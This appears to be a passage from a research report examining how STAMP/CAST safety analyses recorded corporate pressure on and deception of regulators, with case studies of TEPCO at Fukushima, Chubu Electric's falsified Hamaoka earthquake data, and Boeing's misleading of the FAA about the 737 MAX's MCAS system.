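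In *STAMP Applied to Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Disaster* (2016), Daisuke Uesako objected that the commission concentrated on blaming TEPCO and the regulator and described relatively few other factors. Uesako, an official at Japan's environment ministry, wrote this MIT thesis under Leveson's supervision. It uses CAST to explain the accident and STPA to look for weaknesses in the system the government built afterwards.

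### Where TEPCO's influence appears

Uesako lists unsafe control actions for about a dozen bodies, from the plant's operators to the hospitals that were meant to treat radiation injuries. Most entries describe the context, and fewer than half list mistaken beliefs, which Uesako calls mental model flaws.

According to Uesako, TEPCO strongly pressed the regulators to postpone rules and soften their criteria, taking advantage of its greater knowledge and its close relationship with METI. This pressure is the most important fact in the case for capture. The thesis treats it as context for one of NISA's failures, its inability to supervise the industry. It does not include the pressure among the three unsafe control actions of TEPCO's head office: weak protection against tsunamis and severe accidents, inadequate training, and a poor response to the emergency.

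The list of responsibilities helps to explain this. Uesako takes it largely from the principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which a regulator must be free from undue pressure by interested parties. The list therefore includes a duty for NISA to withstand pressure, but no duty for TEPCO to refrain from applying it. It requires TEPCO to report emergencies, but not to give the regulator truthful information in ordinary times.

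The diagrams represent the influence more fully than the text does. Uesako draws the control structure twice, as the government planned it and as it actually worked. The second version adds the label "Pressure" and uses bold arrows for undesirable, unplanned actions. This makes the influence part of the control structure, but the thesis's summary table of unsafe control actions has no entry for it.

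TEPCO's concealment of damage to its reactors is harder to find in STAMP analyses. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the regulator about a cracked steam dryer that he believed someone was hiding. The regulator illegally revealed Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO and told the company to inspect its own reactors. TEPCO kept running them for two years. An investigation eventually found that its executives had hidden far more serious problems, including cracks in the shrouds around reactor cores.

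Uesako tells this story in a later discussion of TEPCO's safety culture, as an example of Leveson's "culture of denial". The term fits the dismissal of Sugaoka's warning but fits the hidden cracks less well, because managers who deny a risk do not believe the warning, whereas executives who hide a crack know it is there.

| What happened | Where the thesis records it |
|---|---|
| TEPCO pressed for later and softer rules. | Context for NISA, and an arrow in the second diagram |
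| NISA set standards that every existing reactor could meet. | Unsafe control action by NISA |
| METI controlled NISA's budget and staff. | Unsafe control action by METI |
| TEPCO's executives hid cracks. | Discussion of TEPCO's safety culture |
| The regulator exposed a whistleblower. | Discussion of TEPCO's safety culture |
| TEPCO and NISA thought a severe accident could not happen in Japan. | Mental model flaw of both |

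The regulator arguably took an unsafe control action when it exposed Sugaoka. This gave other workers a reason to keep quiet, which threatened one of the regulator's few independent sources of feedback.

### Collusion and the other factors

Uesako's criticism of the commission cites its executive summary, but the rest of the thesis relies heavily on the commission's main report. That report is a source for several of the factors that the commission supposedly neglected, such as the unrealistic evacuation drills and the failures of the hospitals. The criticism is fair to the commission's headline verdict but much less fair to its full report.

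Uesako also gives explanations that don't involve collusion. METI rotated its career officials in and out of NISA every two or three years, so few of them became experts. NISA also handled industrial accidents, such as those at petrochemical plants, which took its senior officials away from nuclear safety. Officials also trusted precedent. The design guide required a plant to survive a "short-term" loss of all AC power, which regulators had interpreted since 1977 as no more than thirty minutes. Some people doubted the rule, but one person involved recalled trusting the respected seniors who had written it, so even an honest and independent official might have left it in place.

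The commission found that TEPCO opposed new rules because they could interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, and that the company worked through the industry's federation to delay them. Uesako mentions the shared interest in keeping reactors running, but the CAST entries do not explain why TEPCO opposed regulation, because that opposition is not one of the actions under analysis.

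In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked the regulator's work, recommended that companies prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. TEPCO held that such measures should follow national policy and did no more than the government required. Uesako attributes this to blurred responsibility between the state and private companies. But elsewhere the thesis reports that TEPCO was also pressing the state to require less, so it was following a policy it had helped to keep weak.

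The evidence for capture is strong. The regulators invited companies to help draft rules from the early stages, then chose standards that would not force any existing reactor to close. This allowed companies to postpone measures against tsunamis and power loss. The government also had its own reasons to want this outcome. Japan has little fossil fuel, politicians had promoted nuclear power since the 1950s, and by 2009 it supplied 29% of the country's electricity. In the American dispute over the Minerals Management Service, it was hard to tell whether the agency obeyed politicians or companies. The evidence of direct pressure by a company is better in Japan, but part of that pressure went through METI, so the company's influence is difficult to separate from the government's.

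TEPCO could have prepared better despite weak regulation. Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre, was hit by a higher tsunami and shut down safely. Past tsunamis in the region averaged about three metres in historical records, but Tohoku Electric did its own research and built the plant at 14.7 metres. It made that choice long before NISA existed, so the comparison is little evidence about NISA itself, but it does suggest that a company's own standards can matter as much as its regulator's.

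### A belief that was useful to hold

Uesako mainly attributes the lack of preparation to the "Safety Myth", the shared belief that a severe accident could not happen at a Japanese nuclear plant. It began as what the thesis calls an "explanation on safety". After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many Japanese people opposed anything nuclear, and people lived near many of the proposed sites. In practice, a plant also needed the prefectural governor's approval. Officials and companies therefore assured local people that the plants were safe.

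These assurances later limited what the people who had given them could do:

- **1978.** In a court case over the Ikata plant, the government defended its rules as sufficient and produced documents to prove it. If it had later required preparations for severe accidents, opponents could have argued that the old rules were inadequate.
- **2000.** At a meeting of civil engineers on tsunami risk, a representative of the power industry explained that it was difficult to say "a tsunami larger than expected might possibly occur". The industry had committed itself to plants that would never release radioactivity.
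- **2007.** After an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant, NISA began work on plans for a nuclear accident and a natural disaster at the same time. Local governments and some national agencies objected, partly because of the cost of rewriting their own plans. NISA also felt that the idea contradicted what it had told local governments about safety.

The thesis lists the myth as a mental model flaw for both TEPCO and NISA, but both had reasons to prefer not to find out the truth. In STAMP's usual examples, people with such a flaw would want to correct it. The operators misled by the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, for example, had every reason to want to know the valve's true position.

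In analyzing TEPCO's handling of the tsunami risk, Uesako lists as a flaw the belief of executive vice president Sakae Muto and others that no huge tsunami would come in the near future. As context for the same unsafe action, Uesako reports that TEPCO learned from a study group in 2006 that there was no basis for treating such a tsunami as extremely improbable, and that one could cut off all power to the plant. TEPCO did not take sufficient countermeasures in the next five years.

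These entries may describe different people, since engineers can know things that executives do not. But Muto's reasoning was also convenient. He said that such disasters came less than once in a hundred years, which was longer than a reactor's life. An event that happens once a century on average has about a one in three chance of happening during forty years of operation, so the same figures could have supported an urgent building programme.

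The industry also discouraged research that might have corrected the belief. Uesako, citing an interim report by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, says power companies did not welcome research on nuclear safety because they feared the public might think reactors had safety problems. When a company helps to maintain a gap in knowledge, that gap is more than a flaw in the company's process model, even if its managers sincerely believe what they say.

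The industry representative in 2000 talked about what companies could say, not what they thought. A person who privately expects a larger tsunami but cannot admit it has an accurate process model and makes a misleading statement, so "process model flaw" is the wrong label. The label fits a sincere but convenient belief, but it does not explain why the belief lasted. Uesako's causal diagram of the myth includes lawsuits, paperwork and the regulators' workload among the things that sustained it. It omits the money that companies would have lost by closing or rebuilding reactors, although Uesako writes that fear of shutdowns outweighed fear of accidents.

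When an organization would lose a lot by admitting a problem, better information may not be enough, and the remedy is to change the consequences of admitting it. A legal reform after the accident may have done this by requiring existing plants to meet new standards as knowledge improves, so that a stricter rule no longer implies that the earlier approval was wrong. However, the company still has to pay for the changes, so it still has a reason to find the risk small.

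### The regulator created in 2012

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is an external body of the environment ministry, not of METI, and the Diet approves its five members. Its officials may not transfer to parts of government that promote nuclear power. These changes removed the conflict of interest that NISA had as part of METI, although a government that wants more nuclear power can still pressure the NRA in other ways.

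In January 2016 an IAEA review team said that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. This was encouraging, but came less than four years after the NRA began work. Uesako, who quotes the review, worked for the ministry the NRA belongs to, but still listed ways the new arrangement could fail.

The STPA half of the thesis gives four groups of reasons why the NRA might not regulate effectively:

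- It misunderstands the state of a plant, or the company conceals it.
- It wrongly believes that a rule is unnecessary, or its rules become an empty routine.
- It delays because of staff shortages or outside pressure.
- It makes good rules, and the company does not fully comply.

These entries include both concealment and pressure, which improves on the list of TEPCO's unsafe control actions in the first half. But the first entry combines an honest misunderstanding with a deliberate deception and offers the same remedy for both, regular inspections by people with enough expertise. The thesis says that the NRA must be "immune" to pressure but doesn't explain how to achieve this, though it does suggest that a third party should check the NRA's work.

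The analysis does not cover deception by the company. In normal operation, the head office's only control actions are updating the plant and training the staff. These do not include reporting to the NRA, so the analysis does not cover why a company might report falsely. In an emergency, plant staff do report to the NRA, but the listed reasons for failing to report are a missed or misread signal, not knowing what to do, and a broken communication line. The list does not include a decision to withhold information. Uesako recommends surprise inspections only to stop a company's staff training from becoming a formality, though they would be at least as useful to a regulator when a company prepares for its inspections.

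### The earthquake data from Hamaoka

The first of those four predictions came true at Hamaoka, Chubu Electric Power's only nuclear plant. The plant is in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and it has been shut since 2011. Chubu applied to the NRA in 2014 and 2015 for the safety reviews it needed to restart two reactors. In January 2026 it announced problems with the earthquake data it had submitted.

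Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that Chubu told the NRA it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average as its "representative wave". Employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others that made it look like the average. A committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

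An invented example shows why this is hard to catch. Suppose a company runs 100 calculations, with results spread evenly between 600 and 1,200 units of shaking. They average 900, but the company would prefer to build for 700. It submits the result of 700 with 19 others between 600 and 800, chosen so that all 20 average about 700. Every calculation is genuine, and a regulator who checks the average will find it correct. The company deceives the regulator by withholding the other 80 results. As with the Sewol's load line, officials could check accurately and still be misled.

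Chubu misrepresented how it had selected its calculations, so more inspections of the plant would not have revealed the falsehood. The NRA would have needed to run its own calculations or see every one that Chubu had made. That takes the technical competence that the IAEA team had found lacking in 2016.

The falsification began by about 2012, and the committee linked it to pressure from senior management over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The employees must have known how they chose the waves, but they may still have believed that the plant was safe and the review needlessly slow.

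The fraud is weak evidence of the NRA's independence. A company has less need to deceive a regulator that it controls, but TEPCO hid cracks from its regulator while also influencing the rules, so deception and capture can exist together. The NRA's response is somewhat better evidence. Citing Japanese media, 张 (2026) reports in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (Xinhua, 1 December) that the NRA's secretariat rated the case at the most serious of four levels and that the authorities expect to penalise Chubu by the end of the year. But Chubu had already withdrawn its applications, and its president and chairman had resigned, so a severe rating carried little risk of delaying a restart.

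The NRA would face a harder test with a reactor that the government wants restarted soon. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government has sped up restarts as energy costs rise. There is no evidence that this affected the NRA's handling of Hamaoka, but it is the kind of outside pressure that Uesako listed as a reason for a regulator to delay or relax its rules.

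Whistleblowers at Chubu raised concerns about the data in 2019 and 2021, which senior management dismissed, according to World Nuclear News. Uesako had recommended a separate channel for a company's staff to make anonymous allegations to the NRA when their managers would not listen. Such a channel could give the NRA information that no plant inspection would find, but it depends on workers trusting the regulator to keep their names confidential, which its predecessor failed to do for Sugaoka.

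## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Uesako wanted company staff to have a confidential way to report to the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more open and permanent arrangement. It authorises some of an aircraft maker's employees to do part of its certification work, checking that a design meets the safety rules. In 2011 Leveson suggested this scheme as a model for offshore drilling. Boeing employees were doing such work when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

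### The designee scheme as a model

In her testimony on Deepwater Horizon, Leveson told senators that the FAA could not oversee the design and manufacture of every part of an airliner in detail. The FAA relies on Designated Engineering Representatives, experts in a field such as propulsion or structures who can approve technical data and activities. Some are independent, and others work for the company they check.

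Her recommendation depended on an FAA employee overseeing each representative, and on mechanisms to ensure that representatives are qualified, careful and free of conflicts of interest. She said the details were beyond the scope of her testimony, and claimed only that the scheme "may be appropriate" offshore.

There was a good case for delegating certification. The offshore regulator had too few engineers to challenge what companies told it, and a company's own engineers know a design better than any visiting inspector. Aviation also had an excellent safety record, as American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR, 2019), an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, credited the FAA's process with a major role in that record.

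However, there were already signs that the FAA was not meeting the first condition. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) collects the findings of government auditors. The FAA's audits for 2005 to 2008 contained 45 instances in which the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In 2012, a year after Leveson testified, an inspector general substantiated complaints from FAA staff that their managers were ignoring or overriding efforts to hold Boeing accountable. Oversight was especially weak in the supply chain, where in fiscal year 2014 the FAA oversaw only 4% of the people doing certification work on its behalf.

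Boeing's arrangement also differed from the one Leveson described. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA delegates work to a company as a whole, and a unit inside the company manages the employees who act for the FAA, so the company does more of the supervision. The Boeing case therefore shows the danger of delegation with weak oversight, but it is a less direct test of the scheme she recommended.

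### One employee under two controllers

In a STAMP diagram, a delegate at Boeing belongs in two control loops, the FAA's and Boeing's. In the FAA's loop, the delegate is a sensor, because the FAA learns about the aircraft from what the delegate examines and reports. The delegate may also approve data, and so exercise some of the FAA's control. In Boeing's loop, the delegate is an employee whose pay, workload and deadlines the company sets.

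Delegates work directly for the company, so they are even closer to it than the Sewol's inspectors, who worked for an association that the ferry companies funded. A Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation whistleblowers describes a man named Kucera, who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass. He said this crossed a line "that should not be crossed".

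Even an honest tester would have faced Kucera's difficulty. Finding a fault late in the programme serves the FAA but conflicts with the tester's responsibility for getting the engine through. STAMP can represent this conflict, but only if the analyst draws more than one box for Boeing. Leveson's testimony lists conflicts between several controllers of the same component among the causes of accidents, although the components in her examples are not usually the regulator's own sensors.

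### MCAS and the crashes

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Its nose tended to pitch up in a sharp, high-speed corkscrew turn, which pilots fly in certification tests but not with passengers on board. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

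MCAS relied on a single sensor to read the aircraft's angle to the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly shortly after take-off, and the pilots lost control.

### What Boeing told the FAA

The fullest account of Boeing's dealings with the FAA is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing accepted a statement of facts as true. Two FAA groups had to approve the MAX. One decided whether it met airworthiness standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots of the older 737 would need. The groups had different staff and reporting lines, and received information from different Boeing teams.

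The training group could choose from five levels, A to E. Level B generally meant a computer course that a pilot could finish in hours, and Level D generally meant sessions in a full-flight simulator. Simulators cost millions of dollars, and pilots can't fly passengers while they train in one. Boeing therefore made it a design objective that the FAA would require nothing above Level B. In December 2014, a Boeing technical pilot who dealt with the training group wrote that if the company lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing it tens of millions of dollars.

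The information about MCAS reached the two groups as follows:

- **June 2015.** Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60 to 80% of the speed of sound). This was how Boeing had originally designed it.
- **Later.** Boeing extended the range to about Mach 0.2 to 0.8, which included the low speeds of take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group but not the training group.
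- **August 2016.** The training group provisionally chose Level B, partly because it still believed the original description.
- **November 2016 to December 2018.** By Boeing's admission, two of its technical pilots conspired to defraud the training group, using misleading statements, half-truths and omissions.

According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, news organisations reported after the crashes that Boeing had made MCAS far more aggressive without telling the FAA. At least for the extension of MCAS to a wider speed range, the agreement supports the narrower claim that part of the FAA knew about the change but the part that decided on training did not.

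The deception could also have happened without delegation. The FAA's own staff made the training decision, and the agreement describes the two pilots as members of Boeing's technical team, whose job was to give those staff the relevant information.

### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. The department decided against an independent monitor, partly because it found that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

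The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeal court ruling on the families' challenge, describes what happened next. In May 2024 the department told the trial court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put in place an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A plea deal that July did not lead to a conviction. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial steps. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal did not "secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the appeal court rejected the families' petitions in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear them.

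No court has tried Boeing for the fraud, and the best evidence of it is an admission whose terms the company negotiated. Fortune (2024) reports that Boeing had blamed two low-level employees. Limiting the account to two people served the company's interests. In March 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, of fraud. The admission binds the company, but it does not establish what either pilot intended.

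*Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that in a civil trial in August 2026, Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. This adds little to the evidence on the fraud, because a company can be responsible for a crash without having deceived its regulator.

### How STAMP analysts explained the accidents

Lopes Rose, in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, a 2024 MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, applied CAST to both crashes. The thesis asks why the industry's standard methods of safety assessment did not catch the problem, and finds four weaknesses in the guidance:

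- It did little to integrate human factors with safety.
- It gave engineers limited help in identifying their own assumptions.
- It could not readily capture accidents in which no component fails.
- It dealt poorly with causes that reinforce or cancel each other.

Lopes Rose's slides for a workshop on the analysis include an example of a hidden assumption. Boeing had written down that pilots would recognise a continuous, unintended nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with its own checklist, but not its further assumption that a faulty MCAS would always produce a continuous movement. MCAS actually moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and stopped. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, and after a five-second pause it could start again, so the fault did not look like the one in the checklist.

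This explains how competent and honest engineers could have underestimated the danger, but not why the FAA's training group still had the 2015 description of MCAS in August 2016. None of the four findings concerns delegation, commercial pressure or concealment. The thesis then uses STPA to show how a better method could have exposed the assumptions. Such a method would help a company that wanted to find them.

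In *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model*, David, Momoh and colleagues (2026) draw a control structure with the FAA at the top, Boeing in the middle and the pilots at the bottom. They list delegation among the FAA's failings and correctly call it a structural conflict of interest. But their diagram doesn't show the delegates separately, so it cannot show who had the conflict or how it affected a decision.

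The paper records that Boeing failed to disclose MCAS's full functions to regulators and pilots, "creating transparency gaps". That phrase could describe an accidental omission as easily as the conduct Boeing had admitted five years earlier. The introduction mentions commercial pressure as background to the aircraft's development, but the list of Boeing's failings does not include it. Much of the paper compares the old and new versions of the software, using a simulation to measure how far each one moves the tail. This may help to evaluate the redesign, but it has no bearing on what the FAA knew.

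In an FAA-sponsored project, most of the participating experts from aviation authorities and NASA believed that STPA would catch the MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice, according to *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). The experts gave this opinion after the accidents, and a co-author of the *STPA Handbook* led the project.

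The same experts said that when a better method reveals new safety concerns, manufacturers have little or no incentive to share them with regulators, because doing so could delay certification and invite more scrutiny. This observation matters more for a strategic company, because a better hazard analysis can improve the company's process model and leave the regulator's unchanged.

Analysts can use CAST to examine aviation regulators, so the narrower focus of the thesis on the MAX came from the choice of question. In a 2025 study listed by MIT's STAMP research group (PSAS), Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas examined a helicopter that operates offshore under FAA exemptions. They identified unsafe decisions by its manufacturer and the FAA as well as by crews and operators.

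### The documented facts in a CAST table

The table below is this report's own illustration and does not come from any published analysis. It has separate rows for the two FAA groups and for the different people at Boeing.

| Controller | Responsibility | Context | Unsafe decisions | Process model flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA training group | Set the minimum pilot training | Relied on Boeing's technical pilots for information | Required only Level B | Thought MCAS worked only in high-speed turns |
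| FAA airworthiness group | Decide whether the design met the standards | Separate reporting line; Boeing employees did much of the analysis | Did not ensure that the training group knew of the wider speed range | Not established; may have assumed that the training group knew |
| Boeing's technical pilots | Give the training group all relevant information | Company objective of Level B; fear of blame for losing it | Misled the training group about MCAS | None that explains the deception Boeing admitted |
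| Boeing's delegates | Check the design on the FAA's behalf | Boeing employed them | Not established for MCAS in particular | Not established |
| Boeing's management | Design a safe aircraft; deal honestly with the FAA; let delegates work freely | Competition from Airbus; airlines' training costs | Made Level B an objective without ensuring full disclosure | Thought pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault |

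The entry "none" for the technical pilots matters because they knew that the training group relied on them and had based its provisional decision partly on the narrow description of MCAS. Boeing admitted that they used the group's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. The table puts a deliberate action in their row and the resulting false belief in the training group's row. It also gives Boeing a duty to be honest with the FAA.

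The delegates' row is nearly empty because the evidence about pressure on delegates is general and cannot show what any of them did about MCAS. An analyst who had interviewed them might be able to fill it in.

### Failure to communicate, pressure or deception

Part of the story fits an honest failure to pass on a design change. The 2015 briefing was accurate when Boeing gave it, and the company told one FAA group about the later change. The way both organisations had divided the work made it easy for one group to learn of a change without the other. The Justice Department dates the conspiracy from November 2016, three months after the provisional training decision, so Boeing's admission of fraud does not cover its earlier silence. If this were the whole explanation, it would be enough to report every change to the flight controls to every FAA group whose decisions depend on it.

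Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness group about the change, which is good evidence that it did not plan to hide the change from the whole agency. The disclosure is weaker evidence against a plan to protect Level B training, which would have required misleading only the training group.

Pressure on delegates explains the flaws in the safety analysis better than it explains the false account of MCAS. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which uses the MAX as a case study, describes how Boeing employees did much of the analysis and certification that the FAA nominally oversaw. It also cites a congressional finding that FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification. FAA technical experts told Gates, Miletich and colleagues at the Seattle Times that delegation had gone too far. Boeing said that some of the claims the newspaper had put to it about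 MCAS's certification were significantly mischaracterised.

This evidence is strong for the delegation system but weak for MCAS in particular. The remedy is to protect delegates from their employer so that they can report problems more freely, for example by giving the FAA a say in their appointment and direct contact with them, and by penalising managers who interfere. These protections would not have stopped a technical pilot who was willing to mislead the FAA and was not acting as its delegate.

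Deliberate deception has the most direct support because Boeing admitted it. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, also quoted several internal Boeing messages to the Senate. In one, from 2018, an employee wrote that God had not forgiven them "for the covering up I did last year" (Stumo (2020), in *Statement of Michael Stumo*). The message sounds damning but does not identify what the employee covered up, so it is much weaker evidence about MCAS than the admission.

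Blaming two employees leaves out how the company shaped their incentives. Boeing accepted that they had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly to benefit the company. Boeing had also set the objective they were protecting, and its senior managers could have created the pressure to protect it without knowing about the deception.

The remedies for deception are independent checks and penalties. FAA staff could have tried the final version of MCAS in a simulator at low speed, without relying on anyone's description of it. The $243.6 million fine equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain of being caught. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the expected fine is half the gain. Boeing's other losses were far larger, more than $20 billion by David and colleagues' figures,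 but they came from the crashes and the grounding, which a company that believed its aircraft was safe would not have expected.

It is uncertain how much an honest account would have changed. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, but the Ethiopian pilots did, as Fortune notes, and still could not control the aircraft. Simulator training might have helped them, and a training group that understood MCAS might have questioned the design, but neither would have fixed MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

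### The 2020 law and later findings

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes measures against all three problems. Manufacturers must disclose to the FAA any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses as a delegate for large airliners, and the law forbids supervisors from interfering with the delegates' work. Congress kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent, which is close to enforcing Leveson's conditions.

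Several foreign regulators announced that they would no longer automatically accept the FAA's certification and would evaluate aircraft themselves, according to Forensic Legibility's *Aircraft Type Certification Authority Failure Through Delegated Safety Analysis*. A second regulator can catch the first one's errors only if it does its own tests, because a false statement in the company's documents can mislead both if they rely on the same documents.

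Later findings suggest that keeping delegates independent remained difficult. The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), found communication gaps, weak management and oversight, and a structure that did not ensure personnel were adequately independent. The Senate committee reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was investigating continued undue pressure on delegates. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing under the new law observed a disconnect between senior management and other staff, according to the summary reproduced in *How Safety lapses hit Boeing's reputation* (2024). SKYbrary's *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)* (2025) describes how safety experts again questioned the ODA programme after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in 2024.

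In 2021 the Justice Department also chose to rely on Boeing, having the company report on its own anti-fraud programme instead of appointing an independent monitor. Three years later, the department concluded that Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce such a programme.

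## How the analyses recorded evasion and capture

Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had conspired to mislead the FAA about MCAS. One STAMP analysis of the 737 MAX called the non-disclosure a gap in transparency, and another did not cover it. Analysts of the other four accidents also had to decide where to record a company's dealings with its regulator in the model. They could put the conduct in the company's list of unsafe decisions, in a context entry or in the regulator's process model. They could also treat it as missing or false feedback, conflicting responsibilities or migration, or leave it out.

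| Case and analysis | Controller | What the company did or stood accused of | Where the analysis put it | What the analysis left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns (Spencer) | Federal regulators, as one group | Banks used loopholes, sought out the SEC as their supervisor and won a more favourable capital rule | Context (loopholes, political power); regulators' process model (belief that banks would regulate themselves) | Fraud and deliberate misreporting, which it assumed had not happened; the choice of regulator |
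| Deepwater Horizon (Pereira and colleagues) | MMS | BP broke some rules; the oil industry stood accused of capturing MMS | BP's own row (broken rules, anti-regulatory culture); migration | Industry influence on MMS, apart from a lobbying arrow to Congress |
| Sewol (Kwon and Leveson; Kwon's thesis) | Shipping association, Korea Register and coast guard | The company overloaded the ferry, removed ballast to pass the check, and supplied false figures and documents | Association officer's process model; context; migration; one unsafe action by the third mate | All other intentional illegal acts |
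| Fukushima (Uesako) | NISA, under METI | TEPCO pressed for later and softer rules and hid cracks | Context for NISA; process model flaw of both TEPCO and NISA; conflicting responsibilities (METI) | Hidden cracks, except in a discussion of safety culture |
| 737 MAX (Rose; David and colleagues) | FAA | Boeing misled the FAA's training group about MCAS | Missing feedback and conflicting responsibilities (David and colleagues only) | Concealment (Rose); whether the non-disclosure was deliberate (David and colleagues) |

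### Circumstances, actions and reactions

In every case the analysts left out something important about how the company dealt with its regulator. They often recorded the rest as context for someone else's decision, or as a regulator's mistaken belief. This is clearest in the analyses of Bear Stearns, the Sewol and Fukushima. Their tables show that a regulator was under pressure or believed something false, but show much less about the company that applied the pressure or benefited from the belief.

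Several analyses are exceptions and treat evasion or influence as something a company does. Pereira and colleagues listed the rules BP broke in BP's row, and David and colleagues counted non-disclosure among Boeing's failings. Kwon's thesis listed the false cargo figures as an unsafe action by the third mate. Uesako drew TEPCO's pressure as an arrow in the control structure, and later named concealment and outside pressure among the reasons Japan's new regulator might fail.

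None of them, however, recorded a decision rule for responding to the regulator. On the Sewol, the rule would be roughly that the crew pumps out a ton of ballast for every extra ton of cargo, because the officer checks only how deep the ship sits. An analyst could use that rule to predict what the crew would do if the officer began checking something else, which is much harder to do from an entry such as "gave false figures".

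Of these analyses, Kwon and Leveson's came closest to recording evasion. Its table for the captain includes the crew's use of ballast water to meet the load line, which connects the act to the inspection it was meant to pass. But the table lists this as context, alongside poor morale and the captain's part-time contract. Among the captain's unsafe decisions, it lists too little control to correct the first mate's reduction of ballast, as if the first mate had made a mistake that closer supervision would have caught.

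Spencer's treatment of pay at Bear Stearns comes close in another way. Her entry is part of a decision rule that describes how traders respond to control by their own bank. The same reasoning would apply to a bank facing a capital rule, but she did not apply it to that case.

Her table of control flaws also includes trade secrecy, which a company chose to use to keep its trading strategies from the market. This practice is legal and open, and the entry concerns the market rather than the regulator. Still, the entry shows that an analyst can record deliberately withheld information as missing feedback without accusing anyone of a crime.

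The heading an analyst chooses may affect the recommendations. Spencer's entry on pay led to a specific proposal about pay, while her context entry on the banks' political power led to no recommendation. But an analyst may also list something as context because they have no recommendation to make, since nobody in the control structure seems able to change it. Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

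### Why analysts assume good intentions

Leveson gives a careful version of the premise in her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, which examines an explosion and fire at a Dutch chemical plant in June 2014. She writes that, apart from a few sociopaths, nobody purposely does something they think will lead to an accident. An analyst who starts from this premise has to explain why a dangerous action seemed sensible at the time.

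The Moerdijk accident shows why that helps. In 1977 Shell heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used and found that the two did not react. It later switched catalysts without retesting that assumption. Calling this reckless after the explosion, though easy, would not identify what Shell should change. Leveson asks whether anyone had recorded the assumption and what procedure Shell had for reviewing process changes. The answers could lead to a better procedure, which would protect the plant after the people involved had left.

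Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whom Leveson cites, argues against what *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* calls the Bad Apple Theory, the belief that a system is basically safe except for a few unreliable people in it. He says finding a human error is only the beginning of an investigation, because people have to create safety while trading it off against pressures such as production. An investigator who blamed only the Sewol's first mate would have left in place an inspection that any other first mate could pass in the same way.

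Analysts also hope that avoiding blame will lead people to tell them more. Leveson's *CAST Handbook*, as summarised in Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, warns that when an investigation focuses on blame, people often hide information and deflect the inquiry. Avoiding blame remains mainstream advice. The Energy Institute's guidance for the energy industry, *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), reports that international regulators doubt companies' ability to learn from incidents, and encourages a culture of learning instead of blame.

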